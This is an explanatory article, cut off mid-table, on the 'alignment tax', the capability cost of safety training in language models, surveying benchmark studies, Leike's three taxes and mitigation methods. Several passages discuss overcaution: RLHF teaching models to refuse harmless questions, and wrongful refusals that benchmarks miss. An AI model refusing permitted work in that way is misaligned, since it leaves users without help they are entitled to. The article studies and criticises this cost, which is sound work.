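# Measuring the capability cost of safety requirements in deployed AI systems

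## What a safety requirement is and how its cost can be stated

A safety requirement is any law, standard or developer's rule that a product must meet to reduce harm, whatever its effect on the product's performance. Meeting one usually takes money, delays the product's release, or reduces its ability to do the job people bought it for. People disagree about the size of this cost for AI systems, and much of the disagreement is about what to count and what to compare it with.

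In the simpler case of cars, carmakers meet US side-impact rules by fitting steel beams inside the doors. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) estimates that these beams add $61.38 and 24.3 lb to an average 2019 passenger car. (FMVSS stands for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the US rules for new vehicles.) The owner pays the $61 once, but pays for the fuel to carry the extra weight for as long as the car runs. Front air bags weigh about half as much as the beams and cost six times as much, so even for cars, describing what a safety requirement adds takes at least two numbers, price and weight.

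A language model is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in text, and its developer wants it to refuse certain requests. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a request for help building a bomb, which the model should politely decline. A developer can train a model to do that, but the training adjusts the same internal numbers that produce all the model's other answers. Afterwards the model may also turn away a chemistry student with an innocent question, which is a wrongful refusal, and it may have become slightly worse or slightly better at arithmetic. Nobody can separate the refusals from the rest of the model and measure them alone, so finding their capability cost requires testing the model with and without the safety training and comparing the results.

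### How a language model is made, and where safety comes in

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a large neural network on an enormous body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Askell and colleagues trained their models on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books, with about a tenth from Python code. Developers can address safety even at this stage by leaving some material out of the text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has no particular tendency to be useful to the person typing.

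Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. If some of those answers are polite refusals, the model also learns to refuse politely.

Most developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model on these marks to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF is a powerful way to teach refusal, but it can also teach a model to refuse too much. If the raters are wary of anything that sounds dangerous, the second model will learn to give low scores to answers on those topics, and the language model will learn to avoid many harmless questions. In the literature, "safety training"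 means the parts of fine-tuning and RLHF that aim to make a model decline harmful requests and behave as intended.

Two other measures leave the finished model unchanged. The developer can place a text in front of every conversation that shows or tells the model how to behave. Askell and colleagues did this with 14 invented conversations totaling 4,600 words. They noted that the text takes up part of the limited amount of text the model can read at once, and that processing it every time takes computation. The developer can also add safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A classifier cannot make the main model worse at mathematics, but it adds computation to each request and blocks some legitimate ones.

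Today's leading models go through more stages than those of 2021. Most are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Safety requirements still apply at these same points.

### Scores, points and percentages

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. On HumanEval, one of the benchmarks Askell and colleagues used, the model writes short Python functions, and its score is the share that pass a set of automatic tests.

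If a model scores 80% before safety training and 76% after it, the loss can be stated in three ways. The score has fallen by 4 percentage points, it has fallen by 5% of its original value, and the share of wrong answers has risen by a fifth, from 20% to 24%. All three descriptions are correct, but they sound very different. The gap between them widens near the top of the scale. A fall from 98% to 96% is only 2 points, but it doubles the number of errors, and a user who relies on the model for long chains of work will notice them.

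The performance penalty is the score of the baseline, the system without the safety measure, minus the safe model's score on the same task. In the example it is 80 − 76 = 4 points. The penalty can also be negative. When Askell and colleagues added their 14 conversations before the prompts of models they had trained further on Python, the two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), scored noticeably higher on two coding benchmarks, so their penalty was negative. The smaller models scored lower, apparently because the extra text interfered with the task.

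A penalty of a point or two means little unless both models were given the questions in exactly the same format. On another benchmark, Lambada, where the model must supply the missing last word of a passage, the same researchers did find a small loss, but the layout of the questions changed the score far more than the safety text did.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. One option is the raw base model, but hardly anyone would sell that as an assistant. Nearly any trained assistant looks like an improvement over it, since most of the training went into making the assistant useful. A stricter baseline is a model with the same usefulness training but no restrictions, which a developer has to build on purpose. Simons faced the same problem with cars, because carmakers had been fitting some safety equipment before any rule required it. Simons therefore attributed to each standard only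 the cost of what manufacturers added after the last model year in production before the government proposed that standard, and listed the rest as voluntary.

### The "alignment tax"

Researchers usually call this cost the "alignment tax", though some writers say "safety tax". It is the extra cost of an aligned AI system over an otherwise equal one without the safety work. An aligned system does what the people responsible for it intend; Askell and colleagues define it as one that is helpful, honest and harmless.

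The idea began as a claim about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a careful project to build an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can) would need extra code and testing, and could not always take the fastest route. He estimated that, given the same ideas and computers, the careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that took every shortcut.

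The word "tax" came later. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, crediting the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano shifted the subject from time to ability. He said there might be some tension between an AI that reliably tries to do what its owner wants and an AI that is competent. The tax was the gap between them, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In a comment on Christiano's post about the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah defined the term more broadly, as "extra technical cost for safety". Two years after the talk, Askell and colleagues described the worry that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones, and tested it by running the same benchmarks with and without the safety text.

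The term "alignment tax" has therefore meant delay, lost competence and lost benchmark points, and writers still switch between these meanings. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this debate took place, warns that "tax" can mislead, because the cost may be developers' time, computation or performance as well as money. It also describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes everything useful about it, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. The entry describes the real tax as probably falling between these extremes. Christiano was interested in what to do about the tax, and the summary on the EA Forum gives two approaches. One is to get developers to pay it, through persuasion or agreements among them, and the other is to do research that reduces it.

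The word "aligned" can also mislead, because in this literature it includes "helpful", while a safety requirement is about harm. Training that makes a model both more helpful and more harmless can show a negative alignment tax even when the harmlessness, taken alone, reduced capability.

### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's early language models, separates performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which appeared on LessWrong in January 2023. A performance tax, another name for the performance penalty, is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. There is a tax on a capability if the more aligned model's score, Z′, is lower than the baseline's score, Z. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, such as researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who compare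 answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

Kokotajlo (2020) had made nearly the same distinctions in terms of market competition in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe system could keep up with its rivals in performance, cost and date of arrival. He argued that which of these matters depends on the circumstances. In a race where the first system past some threshold takes everything, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI instead transforms the economy over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but the price does.

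Leike similarly argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in the market for models accessed through a programming interface, because customers can easily switch suppliers. Leike gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and became more widely used, though Leike noted that the products also differed in other ways. A developer can lose customers in this way even if its model's benchmark scores don't fall.

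A much larger tax may be acceptable when the AI is not competing for customers. Leike's example is an AI system that does alignment research. If the computation for that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would add 10% of the development cost, for a total of 11%. That is a significant expense, but a company could pay it.

### Turning a lost score into money

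A four-point loss on a benchmark has no obvious price. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra inference compute needed to recover the points. Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time it answers, rather than during training, and it makes up much of the cost of supplying each answer. If the safer model needs T% more inference compute to raise its score from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%.

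The simplest way to use more compute is "best of n", in which the model writes n answers to the same request and the system keeps the best. In one of Leike's two examples, the safer model always needs the best of 2 to match the baseline, so it does twice the baseline's work, a tax of 100%.

In the other example the safer model needs the best of 4, but only on a tenth of its tasks. Leike multiplied 4 by 10% and got 40%. That counts all four answers on the hard tasks, including the one the baseline would have written anyway. Over ten tasks the baseline writes 10 answers. The safer model writes one answer on each of nine tasks and four on the tenth:

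9 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 13

Thirteen answers instead of ten is a tax of 30%. This counts only the extra answers, as Leike did in the best-of-2 example and in the calculation that gave 11%. (If every answer were counted, always taking the best of 2 would be a tax of 200%.) In general, if a share f of tasks needs the best of n answers, the tax is f × (n − 1), which here is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

The slip does not weaken the idea much, and the idea suits current models rather well. A reasoning model can use more compute by working for longer, so if the safer version needs 1,300 tokens to reach the accuracy the baseline reaches with 1,000, the tax is again 30%.

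Converting lost capability into extra inference compute has two limits. First, something has to pick the best answer. An automatic test can do this for code, but an essay needs a person or another model, whose time or compute must be included in the total. Second, extra compute recovers only what the model can still do some of the time. If a model declines a legitimate request on every attempt, more attempts won't help, so the loss can't be stated as an amount of inference compute.

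### Why cars are a useful comparison

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* gave the US government power over vehicle design. It defines a safety standard as a "minimum standard" for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. The first standards took effect on 1 January 1968, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is now in charge of them.

Car safety rules have been in force for half a century, so researchers can check predictions about their cost against what happened. AI has no comparable record. NHTSA began to evaluate the costs of its rules in 1975, and its contractors take finished cars apart, weigh the pieces and price them. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* announced a set of studies of costs and benefits from 1968 to 2019. Economists have argued for decades over how drivers responded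 to the rules. The comparison with AI is limited, because training can change everything a language model does, while a door beam does not change how a car's engine runs.

### Three positions on the size of the cost

Some researchers hold that safety training removes a substantial part of what a model could otherwise do. Others hold that the loss is small and can be avoided by replacing crude methods with better ones, and that the safer model is sometimes the more capable one. A third position, from the economics of driving, is that the direct loss of capability matters less than how people respond to a safety rule. People who feel better protected may take more risks and so cancel part or all of the safety gain, which economists call offsetting behaviour.

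## The view that safety training costs AI models much of their ability

The argument that safety training greatly reduces a model's ability starts from how neural networks learn. A network uses the same parameters to do arithmetic, write French and respond politely. Each training step shifts those parameters slightly, in whatever direction most improves the score on the current examples. If those examples are all refusals, arithmetic no longer affects the score, so training can make the model worse at arithmetic without lowering the score. Researchers have known about this kind of loss, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least the 1990s.

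Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, make the idea precise for reasoning models. Let J(θ) be the average score, on harmless reasoning problems, of a model with parameters θ, and let θ₀ be the parameters before safety training. Their "safety tax" is

max(J(θ₀) − J(θ), 0)

which is the performance penalty with negative values counted as zero. They then work out how much of the tax arises in a single training step. Safety and reasoning each have a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter giving the shift that would improve that score. If s is the safety gradient, r is the reasoning gradient and η is the size of the step, the safety part of the step lowers the reasoning score by roughly

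−η (s · r)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Imagine a model with just two parameters. If safety calls for a shift of (1, −2) and reasoning for (1, 1), the product is 1 − 2 = −1, and a step of size 0.01 costs 0.01 of the reasoning score. If safety calls for (2, −1) instead, the product is +1 and the same step improves reasoning by 0.01.

Forgetting is therefore possible but not guaranteed, and how much a model forgets depends on how often the two gradients oppose each other in practice. Sun and colleagues think they can remove the conflict by correcting the safety gradient. Pessimists have some reason to expect conflict, because learning to refuse rewards a model for stopping early, whereas solving hard mathematics problems rewards it for continuing. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model for safety after training it to reason,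 so the safety training could overwrite some of its reasoning skills.

Reasoning and safety can also conflict without any further training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3, a family of open models, with its thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, the share of unsafe answers rose at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest rise could be chance. The parameters were identical in both modes, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Working through a request seems to make the models less likely to refuse it.

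### Forgetting in a small model of 2023

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it on ordinary chat conversations and then applied RLHF, using human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained the language model on those answers. Their baseline was the model after chat training but before RLHF, which is fairly strict because that model was already an assistant.

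As the rounds went on, the reward rose, while reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell too. Lin and colleagues plotted these changes as curves without a table of values, so the pattern is clearer than the size of the declines.

The researchers then tried to prevent this forgetting by stopping training early, penalising large changes to the parameters, training only a small add-on to the network, and mixing in some of the original pretraining text. Each remedy preserved some skill but tended to reduce the reward, much as a pessimist would predict. Mixing in old text is the most direct way to prevent forgetting, but the model had learned from 1.2 trillion tokens, and even four times as much old text as RLHF data covered well under 1% of that.

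Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF was one of the simplest remedies Lin and colleagues tested, and it worked best overall. For a given amount of reward, it preserved more of the model's old skills than nearly all the alternatives. Mixing in old training text preserved reading comprehension better, but not translation or common sense.

They think this happens because the two models get answers right partly by using different features of the text. An average of the models can use both sets of features, which are less likely to fail together, but this helps only where the old and new tasks need similar features. In a language model, this is mostly in the early layers, which do basic work such as representing words. To test this, they divided the network's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the early block improved both the reward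 and the benchmark scores.

That result is hard to reconcile with the pessimistic view. If raising reward had required losing reading skill in those early layers, moving the layers back towards their old values should have lowered reward somewhat. Some of the forgetting must have been damage that did nothing for alignment.

The losses that averaging could repair also look small in the larger models. A refined version that used different proportions for different layers raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that even this version did not restore all the lost ability. Their experiments also cannot show how much of the loss came from the harmlessness data, because the preferences covered helpfulness as well.

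### Three reasoning models in 2025

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses in three reasoning models after safety training. The models, each with 32 billion parameters, were s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output (DeepSeek-32B below). All three started from the same chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, but learned to reason from different data.

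Each model was trained for 5 passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the model's private reasoning before every refusal was the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!" In the other, SafeChain, the reasoning was long and varied, and covered why someone might be asking and what harm an answer could do. Training s1.1-32B on eight high-end processors took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain.

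Huang and colleagues then tested reasoning on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level) and MATH500 (a broader set of mathematics problems). For safety they gave the models 1,000 harmful prompts from a collection called BeaverTails, and an automatic judge classified the answers. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in percent:

| Test | Questions | Before safety training | After short fixed refusals | After reasoned refusals |
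|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| GPQA | 198 | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 91.6 | 48.8 | 87.4 |
| Average of the three | | 63.4 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |

The original chat model, which had no reasoning training, averaged 40.8%. Ten minutes of training on short refusals therefore left the model scoring lower than it had before reasoning training. The chat model had given harmful answers to only 16.7% of the prompts, so the reasoning training had itself made the model considerably less safe. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when one kind of training follows the other.

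They tested the other two models only on GPQA. Training on short refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points and reduced harmful answers to 6.3% for DeepSeek-32B and 1.2% for LIMO-32B. Training on reasoned refusals lowered DeepSeek-32B's score by one point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B's score fell 8 points, from 49.5% to 41.4%, but the model became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

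### How much of the loss could be chance

AIME24 has 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 30% with reasoned refusals is a fall from 12 correct answers to 9. A model can easily miss three more questions through luck. The usual measure of luck is the standard error, which for a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 40% score on 30 questions is √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or 8.9 points, and for a 30% score it is 8.4 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, or 12.2 points. A fall of 10 points is less than one standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they take a difference seriously.

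The same calculation for each benchmark gives:

| Test | Fall with short refusals (points) | In standard errors | Fall with reasoned refusals (points) | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 26.7 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 23.2 | 4.8 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| MATH500 | 42.8 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The loss from short refusals is far outside chance. On MATH500 alone, luck would essentially never produce a fall of nearly 17 standard errors.

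The loss from reasoned refusals is less certain, and the headline average is a poor guide to it because it gives 30 AIME24 questions the same weight as 500 from MATH500. Across all 728 questions, s1.1-32B answered 586 correctly before the training and 548 after it. This drop is 2.7 standard errors, so the loss is probably real, but it is about 5 points rather than the 7 in the headline average. LIMO-32B's 8-point loss on GPQA is 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own.

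These figures are calculated as if the two sets of answers were independent. Both versions of a model answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably give smaller standard errors. However, the calculation leaves out random variation in training, which only repeated training runs could measure.

### Did the models lose ability or stop thinking?

A reasoning model does well on hard problems because it works on them at length. Training on DirectRefusal exposed the model 5,000 times (1,000 examples, 5 passes) to reasoning that was only one short sentence long. The model may well have learned to think less about mathematics too. If so, the experiment measured the effect of a badly designed dataset, and a developer could get the same refusals with much less loss of ability.

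Huang and colleagues gave no figures for how long their models reasoned about mathematics after the training, which would have helped to settle this. Their comparison with SafeChain does not settle it either, because the two datasets differ in how much safety they produced as well as in format. Training on the reasoned refusals reduced ability less, but it also left far more harmful answers.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, came closer to changing only the format. They trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on DirectRefusal. Its average over four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, so short refusals damage the smaller model too. They then went back to the original s1.1-7B and had it rewrite each piece of reasoning and each refusal in its own words. After training on the reworded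 examples, the model averaged 48.7%.

The model trained on the reworded examples gave safe responses to 96.3% of prompts across three harmful sets, compared with 99.5% with the original wording and 38.3% with no safety training. Rewording also reduced the loss of ability from 39.3 points to 9.1, which suggests that about three quarters of the "safety tax" for this dataset came from how the examples were worded.

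This does not fully answer the pessimists, because the MATH500 score was still 15.8 points below its starting value. That gap is nearly six standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Part of it may come from examples where the rewording failed, since Xie and colleagues kept the original text for those.

Longer reasoning also did not reliably protect the model. Training on R1-ACT, a dataset with three steps of reasoning before each refusal, cut the average to 21.1%, almost as large a drop as the one-line thought caused. Rewording brought it back to 42.3%. With a third dataset, STAR-1, the average fell to 40.7% and rewording recovered only 3.4 points. Xie and colleagues argue that the damage comes from training on text unlike the model's own, whatever its length. That explanation fits the R1-ACT results well but the STAR-1 results rather poorly.

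The benchmark scores also depend on the token limit. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. Under that limit, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, before any safety training, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. The reasoning model probably failed some questions because it ran out of tokens before answering.

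### What counts as harmful

Huang and colleagues measured safety more crudely than their percentages suggest. One of their harmful prompts asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, which any good bilingual dictionary would supply. Before safety training, s1.1-32B found the word after several hundred words of reasoning, and the judge marked the answer as hate speech and offensive language. After training on reasoned refusals, the model wrongly replied that Spanish has no direct equivalent beginning with the same letter and mentioned some other vulgar words, and the judge marked the answer the same way. The version trained on short refusals declined to answer and passed.

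A harm score that puts this question in the same category as a request for serious help with a crime can't show how much danger the training removed. It also doesn't penalize excessive refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect 0%. Huang and colleagues did not test for wrongful refusal, which could also have lowered their reasoning scores. A model that had learned to write "I should not answer this question!" in its reasoning might occasionally refuse a mathematics problem, and the benchmark would count that as a wrong answer. Both faults hurt users, but a habit of refusing is different from an inability to do mathematics and is probably easier to fix.

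### Losses from general preference training

Safety is usually only part of what developers train for at this stage, and some of the figures cited as evidence of an alignment tax reflect the combined effect of all that training. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) made the strength of alignment adjustable in two models. They trained one added layer on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers, then used an adjustable setting to blend the model's predictions with and without that layer. At a setting of 0 the layer has no effect, at 1 it works as trained, and at 2 the predictions shift twice as far from the originals as they do at 1.

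On GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.2% at a setting of 0 to 72.7% at the normal setting of 1, a serious loss of 9.5 points, or about six standard errors. Llama3.1-8B rose from 57.0% to 60.7%. At a setting of 2, which pushes the models well past their training, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 65.5% and Llama3.1-8B fell to 54.7%, which is little more than one standard error below its score at 0. The same preference data thus made Qwen2.5-7B clearly worse at arithmetic and Llama3.1-8B, if anything, slightly better.

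Zhu and colleagues also traced one loss to a gap in the training examples. At higher settings, Qwen2.5-7B became better at answering a first question but worse at answering a follow-up. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about colored cars in a row of parking spaces. When it was then asked to list the car colors from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and ranked car colors by their popularity over the decades. The preference data contained only single questions. When the researchers gave a model more practice at multi-turn conversation before the preference training, its follow-up answers declined much less, so the loss was not a necessary result of making the model harmless.

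Safety training may also do damage that accuracy scores don't show. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 of them are right. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

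Researchers compared seven pairs of models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families, each pair consisting of a base model and its finished assistant. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose in three pairs and fell in four, by at most 2.6 points. Calibration got much worse in all seven. For Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%, while calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53. With that much overconfidence, the assistant's average confidence must have been about 93%.

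This is some of the better evidence for a large loss of ability, because the effect is big and consistent, and accuracy scores don't show it. It matters to users who rely on the model's confidence to decide which answers to check. But the comparison covers everything developers did to turn a base model into an assistant, so safety training may have caused much of the overconfidence or almost none. Hu and colleagues recovered much of the calibration by blending the model's parameters from before and after that training, as Lin and colleagues had done for reading and translation.

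### A newer model

The models in *Safety Tax* date from early 2025. Latif and colleagues tried safety training on VibeThinker-3B, a 2026 model with 3 billion parameters that competes with much larger systems on reasoning benchmarks. They used two main methods. One, which they call ESPG, makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each step and scores them on a small set of harmful and harmless requests. It then moves the model towards the copies that did well, while pulling it back towards its original parameters. The other is GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

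With ESPG, unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the score on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. With GRPO, the mathematics score fell by ten problems to 88.0%, and unsafe responses hardly changed, at 15.2%. Ten problems out of 200 is 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence for a loss of ability is suggestive at best. If the loss is real, it resembles LIMO-32B's, which also came without a gain in safety.

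Latif and colleagues ran each method once, with very different amounts of training data, so their results are a poor basis for ranking the two. The results do show that a model can become measurably safer with almost no loss in mathematics, but not how much ability it would lose for a much larger gain in safety. ESPG removed about a third of the unsafe responses, whereas the short refusals of 2025 removed nearly all of them. A pessimist can still argue that removing the other two thirds causes most of the loss in ability.

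### Why a modest loss might still matter

The pessimistic view could hold with losses smaller than 30 points if, as Leike suggested, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Leike's tax would be measured in extra computation, so lost scores allow only a rough comparison. With reasoned refusals, s1.1-32B lost 11% of its original average, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 12% of its arithmetic score at the normal setting. VibeThinker-3B lost 0.5% with ESPG. A developer's loss could therefore be above or below 10%, depending on the model and the method.

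Small losses in accuracy matter more on long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake spoils it. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67% of such jobs, while at 96% it finishes 44%.

Customers can also switch to open models, which anyone can download and run without the supplier's external safeguards. Latif and colleagues cite an estimate by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that open models account for roughly 70% of all the tokens that models process.

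In an audit of nine models, Latif and colleagues found that three large commercial models gave unsafe answers to 2.5% to 4.3% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 11% to 22% for small open chat models and about 55% for two small open reasoning models. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if lost ability were the only consideration, because companies that live by selling access to their models would then be the most reluctant to make them safe. But the commercial models are much bigger and differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that safety training took little from their ability. Their makers may be giving up substantial ability and keeping their customers because the models are so far ahead. A supplier with a smaller lead would have less room to do that.

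The argument also depends on rivals not losing the same amount of ability. Customers have a reason to leave a developer that adopts a strict rule alone, but if a law binds every supplier equally, they have no more capable product to switch to. The 10% figure is Leike's guess about how customers would react, and isn't based on any measurement of how many leave after a given loss of ability.

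## The view that the cost is small, avoidable or negative

Every leading AI company now uses some form of RLHF, though no law required them to start. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong essay, treats this as evidence against the view that safety makes models less capable. Even companies that care little about safety adopted RLHF, because it made their products better. The essay gives GPT-4 as an example of a negative alignment tax, since the model is far more useful and far better behaved than the raw model OpenAI built it from.

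The essay argues that people want a system that understands what they are asking for and does it. A model that ignores instructions or fakes results is both badly aligned and less useful, so training that corrects those faults should improve alignment and capability together. The essay also cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved harder problems than its predecessors and did about four times as well on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering harmful requests. Reasoning alone can't explain the improvement on the jailbreak test, since Latif and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3's thinking mode made it less safe.

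A more modest version of the optimistic view needs no gain in capability, only training methods that avoid most of the loss.

### What RLHF did to GPT-3 and GPT-4

The history begins with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, trained with RLHF. Its scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage of text, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and they reduced it by mixing pretraining text into RLHF, a remedy that Lin and colleagues later tested on OpenLLaMA-3B. In simplified form, the training maximized

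R + γL

where R is the average score from the reward model, L is the average log-probability the model gives to samples of its pretraining text, and γ sets how much the second term counts. A change that damages reading comprehension usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text as well, so it lowers L even if it raises R.

This recovered much of the loss, and raters liked the answers just as much. The model's score ended above GPT-3's on HellaSwag but stayed below it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. OpenAI announced that it didn't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities (AIwire, 2022), but the paper's phrase, "minimal performance regressions", was more accurate.

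Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model had no more knowledge than GPT-3, but customers had trouble getting at GPT-3's knowledge because it was a base model, and base models continue text. In an example OpenAI published, someone asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it responded with more requests of the same kind, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old.

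InstructGPT is weak evidence about safety requirements, because its training mainly rewarded helpfulness. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness. The model wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more toxic text when asked to be toxic.

GPT-4 is a better test, since OpenAI had by then added rewards for refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams written for people. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. An average can hide a fall on one exam behind a rise on another, and multiple-choice questions don't test long pieces of work, but a large loss of knowledge would have shown up. Calibration worsened, with the expected calibration error on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice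 test of knowledge, rising about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074. That is still far better than the 0.53 that Hu and colleagues measured for Gemma-3-12B.

### Removing the part of an update that disturbs other tasks

Newer methods try to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that each layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, W. Suppose safety training changes the weights by Δ, and the columns of K are the inputs the layer receives when the model does general tasks. The layer's new output is

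(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

which equals the old output, WK, if ΔK = 0. The changes that satisfy this condition make up the "null space" of K.

In a simple example, a layer has two inputs and one output, and general tasks only produce inputs proportional to (1, 1). Safety training calls for changing the two weights by (3, 1), which would shift the output for the input (1, 1) by 3 + 1 = 4. Subtracting the part of the change that lies along (1, 1), which is (2, 2), leaves (1, −1). This corrected change shifts the output on any general task by 1 − 1 = 0. It still affects a harmful request that produces the input (1, 0), but more weakly, shifting the output by 1 instead of 3.

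Niu and colleagues record the inputs to each layer of a real model while it works on 1,000 problems in common sense, mathematics and code. They find the directions that these inputs hardly use and confine every safety update to those directions. Real inputs use nearly every direction a little, so the researchers have to choose a cutoff, and the protection is only approximate. They prove that a small enough corrected step never makes the safety objective worse, but not how much better it gets. Protecting more tasks leaves less room for safety updates. As the sample grew from about 500 problems to 2,000, general ability improved and safety declined. The correction makes each training step take 5% to 8% longer, which is a small development tax.

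Niu and colleagues tested the method on two chat models. For each model, the table compares it with the rival method closest to it in safety. DPO-S trains the model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and W-DOOR trains it towards refusals and away from harmful answers at the same time. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Llama3-8B before | Null-space method | DPO-S | Qwen2.5-7B before | Null-space method | W-DOOR |
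|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 57.8 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 23.2 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 62.6 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 57.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.6 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 37.2 |
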